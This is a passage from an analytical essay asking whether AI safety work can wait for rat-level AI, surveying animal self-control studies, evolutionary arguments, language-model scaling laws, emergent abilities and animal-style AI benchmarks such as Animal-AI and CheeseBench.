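Results from small-brained animals soon complicated this finding. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) reports that great tits passed the cylinder test 80% of the time, almost as often as crows and apes, though a great tit's brain has a thousandth of the volume of a chimpanzee's. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports the same for three members of the crow family. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that brain size still predicted scores among those birds, even though they equalled primates with much larger brains. *Fish perform like mammals and birds in inhibitory motor control tasks* extends the result to guppies, whose brains are more than a hundred times smaller than the smallest in MacLean's study.

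Cantlon and Piantadosi can explain the performance of crows, which pack neurons about as densely as primates do, but density is unlikely to explain the guppy's. A better defence of their theory is that the cylinder test is too easy. The study of ravens distinguishes stopping a movement, which the cylinder test requires, from the much harder task of turning down a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of "self-control"* also praises the size of MacLean's dataset but denies that it reveals how self-control evolved.

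The choice of brain measure is just as unsettled. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* describes the link between brain size and cognition as still highly controversial after decades of research. Among 39 carnivore species, brain size relative to body size predicted success at solving a problem, whereas MacLean found that absolute brain size mattered most. Nobody could use either measure to decide how large a simulated brain would have to be before it became dangerous.

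### Alexander's two ladders

Even a perfect ranking of animals wouldn't show how long it takes to get from one level to the next. Alexander's two invented intelligence scales differ in exactly this respect. A chimpanzee has 30 points to Einstein's 200 on the first, and 60 to his 100 on the second. At two points a year, the climbs take this long:

| Climb | First ladder | Second ladder |
|---|---|---|
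| Rat to chimpanzee | 10 years | 15 years |
| Chimpanzee to average person | 35 years | 19 years |
| Average person to Einstein | 50 years | 1 year |
| Chimpanzee to Einstein | 85 years | 20 years |

People who wait for chimpanzee-level AI before starting safety work would thus have 85 years before AI reached Einstein's level on the first ladder, but only 20 on the second. The scores and the steady pace are made up, so these figures can't show which ladder is right. To address that question, Alexander wrote in the *Superintelligence FAQ* that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. Einstein needed no further evolution, since he was a product of ordinary variation among people.

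If evolutionary time measured difficulty, the second ladder would allow far too much time between chimpanzee-level and human-level AI. If AI took 15 years to go from rat level to chimpanzee level, it would need only another year and a half to reach human level, rather than the ladder's 19 years.

Several of his dates need correcting. In 2015 he wrote that humans evolved from chimpanzees in a couple of million years, but both descend from a common ancestor, and Levy puts the split at 7 to 12 million years ago. The FAQ also refers to "the few hundred thousand years since australopithecines", but these early relatives of humans lived roughly four to two million years ago. The lines leading to rats and to people separated some 80 to 90 million years ago. These corrections partly cancel out. If the stretch from rat to chimpanzee is 75 million years and the stretch from chimpanzee to human is 10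 million, 15 years for the first would imply two years for the second.

The argument's weak point is the assumption that a short time means a small change. Alexander argued that a few million years is long enough to enlarge a mind and make a few tweaks, but too short to redesign it. But ten million years is about 400,000 generations at 25 years each. Levy repeats the familiar statement that people and chimpanzees share 98.8% of their genes, but that figure refers to matching DNA letters, and 1.2% of three billion letters is 36 million. Most of those differences probably do nothing, but the rest could include many changes to how the brain works.

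A step that took evolution a long time wasn't necessarily hard. Alexander imagined a world in which 199 eyes are no better than two, but an animal with 200 eyes rules the planet. The hard part would be evolving the first eye. Evolution might then take ages to reach 200, because eyes use a lot of resources and dozens of them are useless. He suspected that large brains were similar, because they need a lot of food and weren't worth much until their owners could invent technology. If so, the tens of millions of years before apes appeared are no better a measure of difficulty than the few million years since. Engineers don't have to find food for a machine, so they might get from rat-level to human-level intelligence quickly.

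### Crows, dolphins and octopuses

Alexander also wrote in 2015 that dolphins are almost as intelligent as humans and last shared an ancestor with us about fifty million years ago. He reasoned that either both lineages evolved the machinery of intelligence independently, or that ancestor, which was probably no smarter than a rat, already had most of it. He favoured the second explanation and concluded that the first rat-level AI would contain most of the discoveries needed for a human-level one.

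The claim about dolphins is greatly exaggerated. Cantlon and Piantadosi place their self-control alongside that of apes and elephants, which is impressive but far below human ability. Dolphins have no known counterpart to human language, and they don't accumulate technology, although living in water without hands would make that hard. The date is also wrong, since our common ancestor with dolphins lived more than 80 million years ago. With both corrections, the dolphin example suggests only that something like ape-level intelligence evolved more than once.

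Crows are better evidence for that. Their ancestors split from ours over 300 million years ago, yet they make tools and perform about as well as monkeys on many tests. They can also match pairs by whether the items in each pair are the same or different, though apes learn this more readily. Octopuses are even more distantly related to us. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025) note in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* that octopuses use tools, although their last common ancestor with mammals was presumably a tiny worm with very little intelligence.

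Octopus intelligence undermines Alexander's preferred explanation, because the last common ancestor of octopuses and people was a wormlike animal that can't have had most of what either needs for a flexible mind. An equally worrying possibility is that there are several routes to such a mind, none of them especially hard to find. But crows, dolphins, octopuses and the other apes all stopped well short of human intelligence, so their success is weak evidence that the last step to it is easy.

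### Was the last step a fluke?

The hard-steps model implies that the evolution of intelligent observers may have been extremely unlikely. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed the model in 1983, after noticing that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly ten billion years. He saw no reason why the time evolution takes should be related to the lifetime of a star. If intelligent observers usually evolved in much less time than a star lasts, we ought to have appeared earlier. If they usually take far longer, almost no planet produces any, and the few that do tend to produce them late in their star's life.

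Suppose that evolution must complete n steps, each of which would normally take much longer than the time available, T. On the few planets where all of them happen before T, the chance that they have happened by some earlier time t is:

chance = (t / T)ⁿ

If intelligent life requires n unlikely evolutionary steps, and all of them happen while the planet is habitable, the last one happens on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. That is halfway for one step and four-fifths of the way for four. Carter suggested one or two steps. In later climate models, Earth stays habitable for only another one to two billion years, which puts us 70 to 80% of the way through and is consistent with two to four steps.

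Carter's candidates for hard steps were the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps and found *Homo sapiens* on all of them. If the lists are right, the speed of our evolution since the split from chimpanzees doesn't show that the step is usually quick, because observers like us exist only on planets where it happened.

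Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. A trait that seems to have evolved only once may also have evolved in lineages that died out, so it need not be as improbable as people usually assume. Plants can photosynthesise because an ancestor took in bacteria more than a billion years ago. This long seemed to be a unique event, until biologists found that an amoeba had acquired similar structures from different bacteria about 100 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out early enough, nobody would have learned of them. A successful species can also keep rivals from evolving, or destroy the conditions in which it arose.

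They apply this to humans by suggesting that our ancestors may have "pulled up the ladder" by driving out competitors such as Neanderthals. This example is less persuasive than the amoeba, because Neanderthals were close relatives and may have inherited the decisive changes from an ancestor we shared. Mills and colleagues offer a testable alternative to Carter's model and don't claim to have disproved it. They think humans appeared late because the Earth's surface took billions of years to become habitable for them. If so, our intelligence may not be a fluke, but we can't tell from either their account or Carter's how hard the last step would be for engineers, who already know it is possible and don't have to wait for mutations.

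### What natural selection rewarded

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepts that human abilities rose abruptly but denies that AI must follow the same course. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his argument at length. He argues that a chimpanzee gains little from a talent for science, technology or passing on knowledge, so natural selection did little to improve these talents. Simple changes might have made chimpanzees much better at them, and such changes could spread quickly once they became advantageous. AI developers, by contrast, reward usefulness from the start. They will adopt simple improvements as they find them, so Christiano expects AI's usefulness to grow much more steadily.

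*Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives a 50% chance that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that people will keep finding every simple and powerful improvement to AI. Researchers can overlook a big idea just as evolution can, as they did when they neglected neural networks for years after a critical book on the subject. They also train systems on what they can measure, and may get important abilities they didn't aim for.

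Another objection is that culture may become useful abruptly even when the underlying skills improve smoothly. If each learner copies a technique correctly with probability p, it passes through about 1/(1 − p) learners before someone makes a mistake. That is ten learners at 90% accuracy, twenty at 95%, and a hundred at 99%. A species that became slightly better at copying could suddenly start to keep its inventions, whatever traits natural selection had favoured before.

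Christiano's point about selection seriously weakens the evolutionary argument, but it gives little reason to delay safety work. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* notes that his steady takeoff is still much faster than any mainstream forecast. Steady progress would give people more warning than a sudden jump, but not necessarily enough.

A related argument compares AI training with evolution. Evolution built brains slowly, and brains then learned so much faster that civilisation outpaced it. Some people expect AI training to produce a similar leap, which they call a sharp left turn. Quintin Pope objects to this argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. One reason to share his doubts is that most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies, so our ancestors gained enormously once they could pass knowledge on. AI developers can already copy a trained system and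 train new ones on the written record of human culture, so they shouldn't expect that particular leap.

### No single ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) rejects both of Alexander's ladders because he thinks intelligence isn't a single quantity. He challenges readers to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them a parrot, an octopus and a gorilla. He points out that every living species has been evolving for equally long and that each has its own mixture of mental skills. He says a squirrel can remember for years where it buried several thousand acorns. He gives no source for this, and people are better at this kind of memory than he implies. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an experiment in which people learned more than 2,500 new pictures in about five hours.

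Some rankings hold up across tests. Apes learn the rule behind a series of choices faster than African and Asian monkeys, which learn it faster than lemurs and their relatives. Outside the primates, the order soon breaks down. Pigeons have learned to tell short sequences apart in a few hundred trials, whereas rats have needed thousands to do better than chance. Cantlon and Piantadosi agree that no single definition of intelligence fits all species, although their theory depends on some general capacity that varies from one to another. A rough scale may be good enough to compare a lemur with a chimpanzee, but not a rat with a crow, and it is even less suited to comparing either of those with a machine.

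The lack of a single scale of intelligence is also a problem for people who said AI safety work could wait until AI matched a rat, because they assumed that a machine below the rat must also be below every level that matters. Kelly expected machines to surpass people in many respects, but no one machine to surpass them in all. Such machines could still be dangerous, since a species can be controlled by another that it surpasses in some respects. Alexander's FAQ gives the example of lions, which are bigger, stronger and faster than people but are kept by people in zoos.

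## Experiments on scaling up machines

The effect of size alone is easier to test in machines than in animals. In a scaling experiment, researchers train the same design at many sizes, measure each version's error, and look for a formula that links error to size. If the formula holds over a wide range, they can use small, cheap systems to help predict what a large one will do. Most of these experiments use language models, which learn by predicting how a text continues.

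### How error falls with size

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and its training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The model's error, called the loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. An average loss of 3 across tokens means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^−3, or about 5%.

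A scaling law is a measured formula linking a model's error to its size, data and compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L(C) is the loss of a model trained with compute C, though C can also stand for the number of parameters or the amount of data. L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches, since nobody could predict every word of a text. A sets the size of the part above the floor, and α sets how fast that part shrinks as C grows.

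*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reported the best-known early measurements. Its models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Fitting the formula without a floor gave an α of about 0.05 for compute, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. A loss of 3 would fall to 2.67, and the typical probability of the right token would rise from 5% to 7%. Halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The gains were small, but the trend showed no sign of levelling off.

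The shape of the network hardly mattered. One with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers.

Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a model should have 5.5 times the parameters but be trained on only 1.8 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. The earlier team had used one training schedule for every run, which made training on less text look worse than it was. To test their own rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion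 tokens, and beat it on a wide range of tasks.

One of their formulas contained a mistake of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published graph and found that the formula fitted them badly, because the program that fitted it had stopped too soon. It implied that a model should read about 70 tokens per parameter, though Chinchilla had read 20. Their corrected version agrees with the 20:

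L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Gopher, the parameter term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.13, which add to the floor to give a loss of 2.00. For Chinchilla, each term is about 0.08 and the loss is 1.97. With ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, Chinchilla's loss would fall to 1.92. That drop is less than 3% of the total loss, but about a third of what the two terms add to the floor.

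### From error to real tasks

People want a model to answer questions or write programs, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee that it will do either better. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, try to predict test scores directly from compute. The researchers, who worked at Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and fitted this formula:

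−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests. The formula, fitted to smaller models, predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute with an average error of two percentage points across twelve tests. The largest error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems.

Other forecasts span larger increases in compute. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) predicts a model's accuracy late in training from versions saved when it had used about an eighteenth of the compute, with typical errors of one or two points. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), forecasts were useful only if the largest model they were based on had at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. But in 2023, OpenAI successfully forecast GPT-4's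 average performance on a set of programming problems from models with a thousandth of the compute.

These successes may not be typical. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores fell as models grew, rose and then fell, jumped, scattered widely or showed no trend. On a test of common sense, scores moved up and down with scale in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used more answer choices and differed in other details. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that standard formulas made errors about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones. A neural network trained to make the forecasts had an average error of 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for the usual formula.

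The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because forecasts work best when the training recipe stays the same, the larger model isn't too much larger, and the smaller ones can already do the task a little. Krajewski and colleagues dropped all results less than five points above chance because they were too noisy to fit. Their law therefore describes how an ability grows after it appears, but warning of a dangerous ability requires predicting when it will appear. The forecasts also cover only a short period, since a hundredfold increase in compute takes a little over three years if developers quadruple it annually.

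### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models score no better than chance and large ones suddenly do much better. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In one test of arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters, when its score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA made a similar jump at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted these jumps by extrapolating from the results of smaller models.

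In a 2023 reply, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that many of the jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets credit only if it completes all of them correctly. If it gets each step right with probability p, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability p^10. The last column of the table gives the number of steps at which the model's chance of a perfect run falls to one half, which is ln(0.5) / ln(p).

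| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing ten steps | Steps at which the chance is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% | 1.4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 11% | 3.1 |
| 90% | 35% | 6.6 |
| 95% | 60% | 13.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 69 |

Raising the success rate per step from 60% to 80% barely changes the final score, but the smaller rise from 80% to 95% takes the score from 11% to 60%. Anyone who looked only at completed tasks would think the model had suddenly learned something.

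Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of marking the whole answer right or wrong, the score rose smoothly with model size. Asking more questions also made the improvement look smoother, because a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a test of a hundred. They also looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of the examples, and found that more than 92% of its claimed jumps appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the answer to match exactly, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the right option highest. By choosing a strict enough scoring rule, they also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported such jumps.

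Wei and colleagues had already seen that exact matching could hide gradual progress, but they didn't think it was the whole explanation, because abilities also appeared abruptly on questions with a single short answer. The multiple-choice scoring rule explains some of this. If a model's probability for the right option rises from 20% to 30% while the most likely wrong option stays at 29%, the model gets no credit until the right option passes 29%, and then gets full credit. But for the score on a whole test to jump, this has to happen on many questions at about the same model size, and the scoring rule alone doesn't explain why it would.

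Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models by their loss instead of their size. On some tasks, performance improved sharply only once the loss fell below a certain value, even when performance was scored on a continuous scale. Models of different sizes with the same loss did equally well if they shared a design and a source of training text. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes even in very small models. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes another possibility, that many apparently separate abilities come from one gradual improvement in how well larger models learn from the examples in a prompt. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats it as contested whether abilities appear suddenly. The choice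 of scoring method probably explains most of the original examples, but not all of them.

Who is right matters less for safety than it might seem. Someone who tries to make a nerve agent in ten steps and gets nine of them right usually has no nerve agent, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that tracks the danger. But if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, testing the steps separately can give people an earlier warning. An unknown threshold is then easier to manage, as long as somebody has identified the right steps and is testing them.

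Real models also depart from the simple formula. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. A model that stayed 99% accurate would have an even chance of reaching turn 69 without a mistake, but the best of these models, with 32 billion parameters, fell below even odds within 15 turns. The models became less accurate as they went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made them more likely to make new ones. Larger models lasted longer but were still affected by their earlier mistakes, and training models to reason at length before answering fixed this problem.

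### Size and method

That training had a very large effect. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, couldn't complete even four steps of the running total when it had to answer at once. R1, the version that reasons before answering, completed over 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 completed over 2,100. Much of the progress since 2020 has come from changes in method rather than scaling.

One method is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind people prefer. Another is reinforcement learning on reasoning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Developers have also given models tools, such as search engines and programs that run code. A small model that can use a calculator doesn't need GPT-3's 13 billion parameters to add three-digit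 numbers.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) helps to separate the effect of size from that of method. Using thousands of models from 2022 to 2026, the researchers estimated the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute, counting only the compute used for initial training on text. On four of six tests, a limit fitted to one generation of models also fitted the next, so compute largely determined how well the best models could do. On hard mathematics problems the limit kept rising, and newer models beat older ones that had used as much compute. The researchers checked leading models on a 2025 mathematics competition and found no clear sign that leaked exam answers explained such gains.

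They also compared finished models with models that had been through only the initial training. The latter were already close to the limit on tests of knowledge, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. Model size and training text seem to supply most of what a model knows, while later training makes a large difference to what it can do with that knowledge. Some of the improvement credited to better methods may come from extra compute, since reinforcement learning and long reasoning use a great deal of it and the study doesn't count it.

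How large a model must be to gain an ability also depends on how it is designed and trained. Wei and colleagues describe an experiment in which training on written instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only much larger models. Soon afterwards, another team got the benefit in smaller models of a different design. Similarly, on a broad test of knowledge, Gopher needed 280 billion parameters to do much better than chance, while Chinchilla needed 70 billion. A danger threshold for parameter count based on tests of Gopher would have been four times too high for Chinchilla.

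### From rat to human by scaling up

In his 2015 post on the blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander suggested that going from a rat brain to a human one is "just a matter of scaling up". He thought adding processing power, simulated neurons or connections might be enough. One commenter granted this might turn a rat into a human, but doubted it would go much further. The commenter expected each enlargement to run into mental shortcuts that had worked well at the old level but got in the way at the new one.

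Some later results support Alexander. Given one worked example, GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the design was at fault and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google's PaLM later passed the test with the same kind of design as GPT-3 and 540 billion parameters. GPT-3's developers had suspected that a new design was needed when a larger model was enough, which is the kind of mistake Alexander thought people were making about rats.

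But new ideas were also necessary. Almost all these experiments use the transformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, so a developer who only enlarged the systems of 2015 would have been enlarging a different type of network. The commenter was also partly right, since performance on some tasks does get worse as models grow, and their own mistakes still led larger models into further errors. Developers dealt with the second problem in years rather than generations, by changing how they trained the models.

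Another limitation is that the experiments used language models, which learn from text that people wrote and never had to learn to find food or avoid predators. The results are good evidence that a machine which imitates human writing improves as it grows, but only indirect evidence that a machine with a rat's abilities would develop a person's. They fit a more modest version of Alexander's claim, in which much of the progress comes from scale and the rest from a steady supply of new methods. That version offers little support for waiting, because a new method can greatly improve a system that hasn't grown.

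A direct test would need to start with a machine the size of a rat's brain, and nobody knows how large that machine would be. People sometimes treat each parameter as a synapse, the junction through which one neuron signals to another. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's later blog, used this comparison to estimate that GPT-3 was about a thousandth the size of a human brain, which has over 100 trillion synapses. A rat's neocortex has about a thousandth as many neurons as a person's, so if the number of synapses per neuron is similar, GPT-3 was roughly the size of a rat's brain. Yet GPT-3, unlike a rat, could write an essay but couldn't have found its way around a room.

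Parameter counts are a poor measure even for comparing one machine with another, as Gopher and Chinchilla showed. Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so two models with equal counts can do very different amounts of arithmetic. Chinchilla's training text was also thousands of times longer than what a person hears in twenty years, which is about 220 million words at 30,000 a day. A parameter stays fixed once training ends, whereas a synapse keeps changing, and its effect depends on the timing of the signals that reach it.

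GPT-3 was ten thousand times smaller than a human brain if ten parameters do the work of one synapse, but only a hundred times smaller if one parameter does the work of ten synapses. Even if parameter counts doubled every year, machines would reach the size of a human brain almost seven years later under the first assumption than under the second.

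## Testing AI on tasks that animals can do

To find out whether an AI has reached the level of a rat, researchers can give it the tasks that psychologists give to rats, since they can't judge its level from its size. A common view in 2015 was that AI would master such tasks well before it could do anything that takes a clever human.

### The Animal-AI tests

By 2019 AI had beaten people at Go and StarCraft, but developers usually tested a system on the game it had trained on, or on something very similar. Psychologists who study animals avoid this, because they want to see how an animal behaves when it first meets a problem. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Beyret, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simulated laboratory for testing AI the same way. The AI steers a ball around a small fenced arena and sees through a single camera. The ball can move forwards or backwards, turn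 and push things, but can't pick anything up. Green and yellow balls stand for food, and touching a red ball or a red patch of floor ends the attempt. By adding walls, ramps, tunnels and boxes, researchers can copy many classic animal experiments.

*The Animal-AI Testbed and Competition* (Crosby, Beyret and colleagues, 2020) describes 300 such tasks, each in three slightly different versions. In a detour task, the AI has to move away from food it can see to get round a barrier. In a hidden-object task, the food passes out of sight and the AI has to search where it went. Chicks a few days old can keep track of a hidden object. In a spatial elimination task, the AI never sees the food being hidden and has to work out where it is by ruling out the places where it isn't. In a tool task, the AI has to push or pull something to bring the food within reach.

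Sixty teams spent four months training AI for a competition in 2019. They could build any practice arenas they liked, but the organisers kept the tests secret. The table shows the percentage of tests passed in seven of the twelve categories.

| Task | Hand-written program | Average entrant | Best entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory tasks | 57 | 61 | 76 |
| Choosing between two visible options | 73 | 76 | 88 |
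| Detours | 0 | 18 | 31 |
| Spatial elimination | 0 | 14 | 26 |
| Hidden objects | 0 | 8 | 26 |
| Falling or supported food | 41 | 31 | 44 |
| Tool use | 1 | 3 | 10 |

The hand-written program steers towards food-coloured pixels and away from harmful ones. The averages cover only the entrants that beat this program overall, and the best scores in different rows may belong to different entrants. Most entrants could go to food in plain view, but few could find food that was out of sight. When food was falling or held up by something, the average entrant did worse than the hand-written program. Many entrants ignored food in the top half of their view, presumably because their developers had mostly trained them with food on the ground. The winner's developer, Denys Makoviichuk, had added a small reward for moving upwards, which made the AI seek out ramps.

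*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 of the AIs entered in the competition, using 40 of the tasks. The children earned 61% of the available points on average, and the AIs 34%. The two groups did about equally well at reaching food in the open and choosing the better of two rewards, but the children did much better on detours, elimination and hidden objects. Both groups did badly at tool use, though at least six children solved every task.

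The children had twice as long as the AIs for each task, while the AIs had months of training. But the AIs also made mistakes that having less time wouldn't explain on its own. They did much worse at a simple food-finding task when the walls and floor were an unusual colour, which suggests that they had learned shortcuts that worked only in familiar surroundings. The study shows that AI in 2019 fell well short of children, but it doesn't show how AI compared with animals such as rats, because no animals took part.

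Later systems also had difficulty in the arena. *The Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Slater and colleagues, 2023) tested a newer learning system, Dreamer-v3, among others, and described some of the experiments as too hard for the best AI. *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena. Each model received a picture, wrote down its reasoning, and gave commands such as "turn 90 degrees" or "go forward 10". The models completed some tasks on the two easiest levels and very few beyond them. They never did better than the ten best entrants of 2019, and the children beat them at every level. Showing them a worked example made little difference.

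Some of these failures came from the controls. A model received a new picture only after carrying out a set of commands, so if it turned right round it could miss food that lay to one side. The models often lined up almost correctly with the food and then rolled past it. They were also limited to 30 sets of commands per task, whereas the children could adjust their course at any moment. The result is therefore better evidence of how well the models could steer than of how well they understood hidden objects. All three models have since been replaced by much stronger ones.

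### Rat experiments in text

*CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) compared AI with rodents more directly. It turned nine laboratory experiments on rats and mice into small worlds drawn with text characters. In one, the radial arm maze, the animal has to collect food from four of eight arms without going back to an arm it has already visited. The AI could move forward, turn left or right, or stay still, and it had to discover the goal of each experiment from its rewards.

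By the spring of 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 had succeeded in an average of 86.7% of trials, compared with 78.9% for rodents and 38% for a program that moved at random. It solved the radial arm maze in every trial, while the best of the smaller, freely available models solved it in 10%.

The lead is uncertain, however. Bugaud estimated the rodents' success rates from published learning curves and warns that they are only rough reference points. He also let each model use the best of three ways of drawing each world. Using only the standard overhead map lowers scores by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72% and 82% and could erase its lead. In the water maze, the map also showed the escape platform, which a swimming mouse can't see.

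The result was reversed in one experiment, the shuttle box, where a signal warns the animal that a shock is coming and it has to cross to the other side in time. Rats avoid the shock about 70% of the time, but most of the leading models did so in only 10 to 40% of trials. A simple program that learned by trial and error, without using language, avoided it every time, though it failed completely in the spatial mazes. Bugaud suggests that the leading models may have been too cautious about acting early. He says the scores measure a model together with its interface, since changing details such as how many past moves the model could see raised one small model's score from 20% to 57%.

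Hassabis's goal of rat-level AI covered everything a rat can do. These tasks cover only nine of those abilities, and they leave out smell, muscles and a moving body. They show that the reasoning in a rat's maze is no longer difficult for AI, but they don't test whether AI could find its way through a real maze.

### Seeing and handling objects

Newer tests use pictures and simulated objects, and the results vary greatly. *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) contains 85 problems that nobody can solve at a glance, such as following a tangled rope from one end to the other or counting the patches of cloth that match a template. Three people solved 96.1% on average. In July 2026 the best AI, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which then topped most rankings for reasoning and coding, solved 3.5%. AI agents that could write and run their own image-processing programs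 solved 25 to 51%, but they often failed to notice when those programs had gone wrong.

*StateSight* (August 2026) found a similar weakness. On three kinds of problem that require working out hidden spatial structure from clean images, GPT-5.5 got 59%, 33% and 28% right, and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse on all three.

The models released in the autumn did much better on other tests. *SpaceAct* (Shi, Yuan et al., 2026) tested ten models on 44 hard building tasks and mechanical puzzles in a simulated world. In one, the model has to pass an oddly shaped block through holes in a series of walls. It chooses where to point the camera, reads positions from rulers in the scene and specifies each movement exactly. If the block hits a wall, the simulation stops and shows where. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 93% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 84% and Gemini 4 Argon 66%. The other seven models averaged 26%, and random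 moves solved 7%.

Shi and colleagues also looked for the cause of the remaining mistakes. On a set of difficult tasks, the three strongest models averaged 65 points out of 100, with about five collisions per attempt. Giving them a correct plan raised the score to 80, but they collided just as often. When the researchers also gave them the exact positions of the objects, the score rose to 97 and collisions almost disappeared. The models' main difficulty was therefore judging from pictures precisely where things were, a judgment a cat makes by sight whenever it jumps onto a shelf. The simulation also paused while a model was thinking, so it didn't test whether the models could act in real time, as a cat must when chasing a bird.

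AI has scored higher than people on some spatial questions. *FlowBench* (2026) includes questions about real scenes, such as which of several objects is closest to another. GPT-6 Astra got 94% of these comparisons right, and people got 87%. On questions about whether objects were within a certain distance, it scored 86% and people scored 71%. But people and models answered different selections of the questions, and people did better than all the standard models on simulated scenes.

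The results are just as uneven within a single test. In *Geometric Parrots* (2026), ten models averaged 63% on questions about physics but only 40% on questions about routes and connections. Claude Opus 5 scored between 48% and 83% depending on the type of reasoning. An average of such scores would not be a sensible way to rank a model above or below an animal. Many of the tests also require counting, using labels or answering written questions, which no rat can do, so a poor score doesn't show that a model is less capable than a rat.

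### What a cat knows

LeCun thinks these weaknesses are fundamental. In July 2026 he told an audience in Paris that there were still no domestic robots and no cars that could drive themselves anywhere, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* quotes him as saying that machines could not do what a ten-year-old can, "or even what a cat can do". He also warns that no robot yet matches a rat in understanding the physical world, according to tportal's *ChatGPT, Claude i Gemini nisu budućnost AI-a u robotima*, a Croatian account of a BBC report.

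In a Wired interview quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun's 'world model' AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, Yann LeCun agreed that language models were becoming really good at writing code, but said this would not lead to human-level intelligence "at all".

He supports this with a calculation, which 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reported for the Chinese site DoNews at the end of November. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, which is nearly all the public text on the internet. At three bytes each, that is 60 to 90 trillion bytes, and LeCun rounds it to 100 trillion. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about two million bytes a second:

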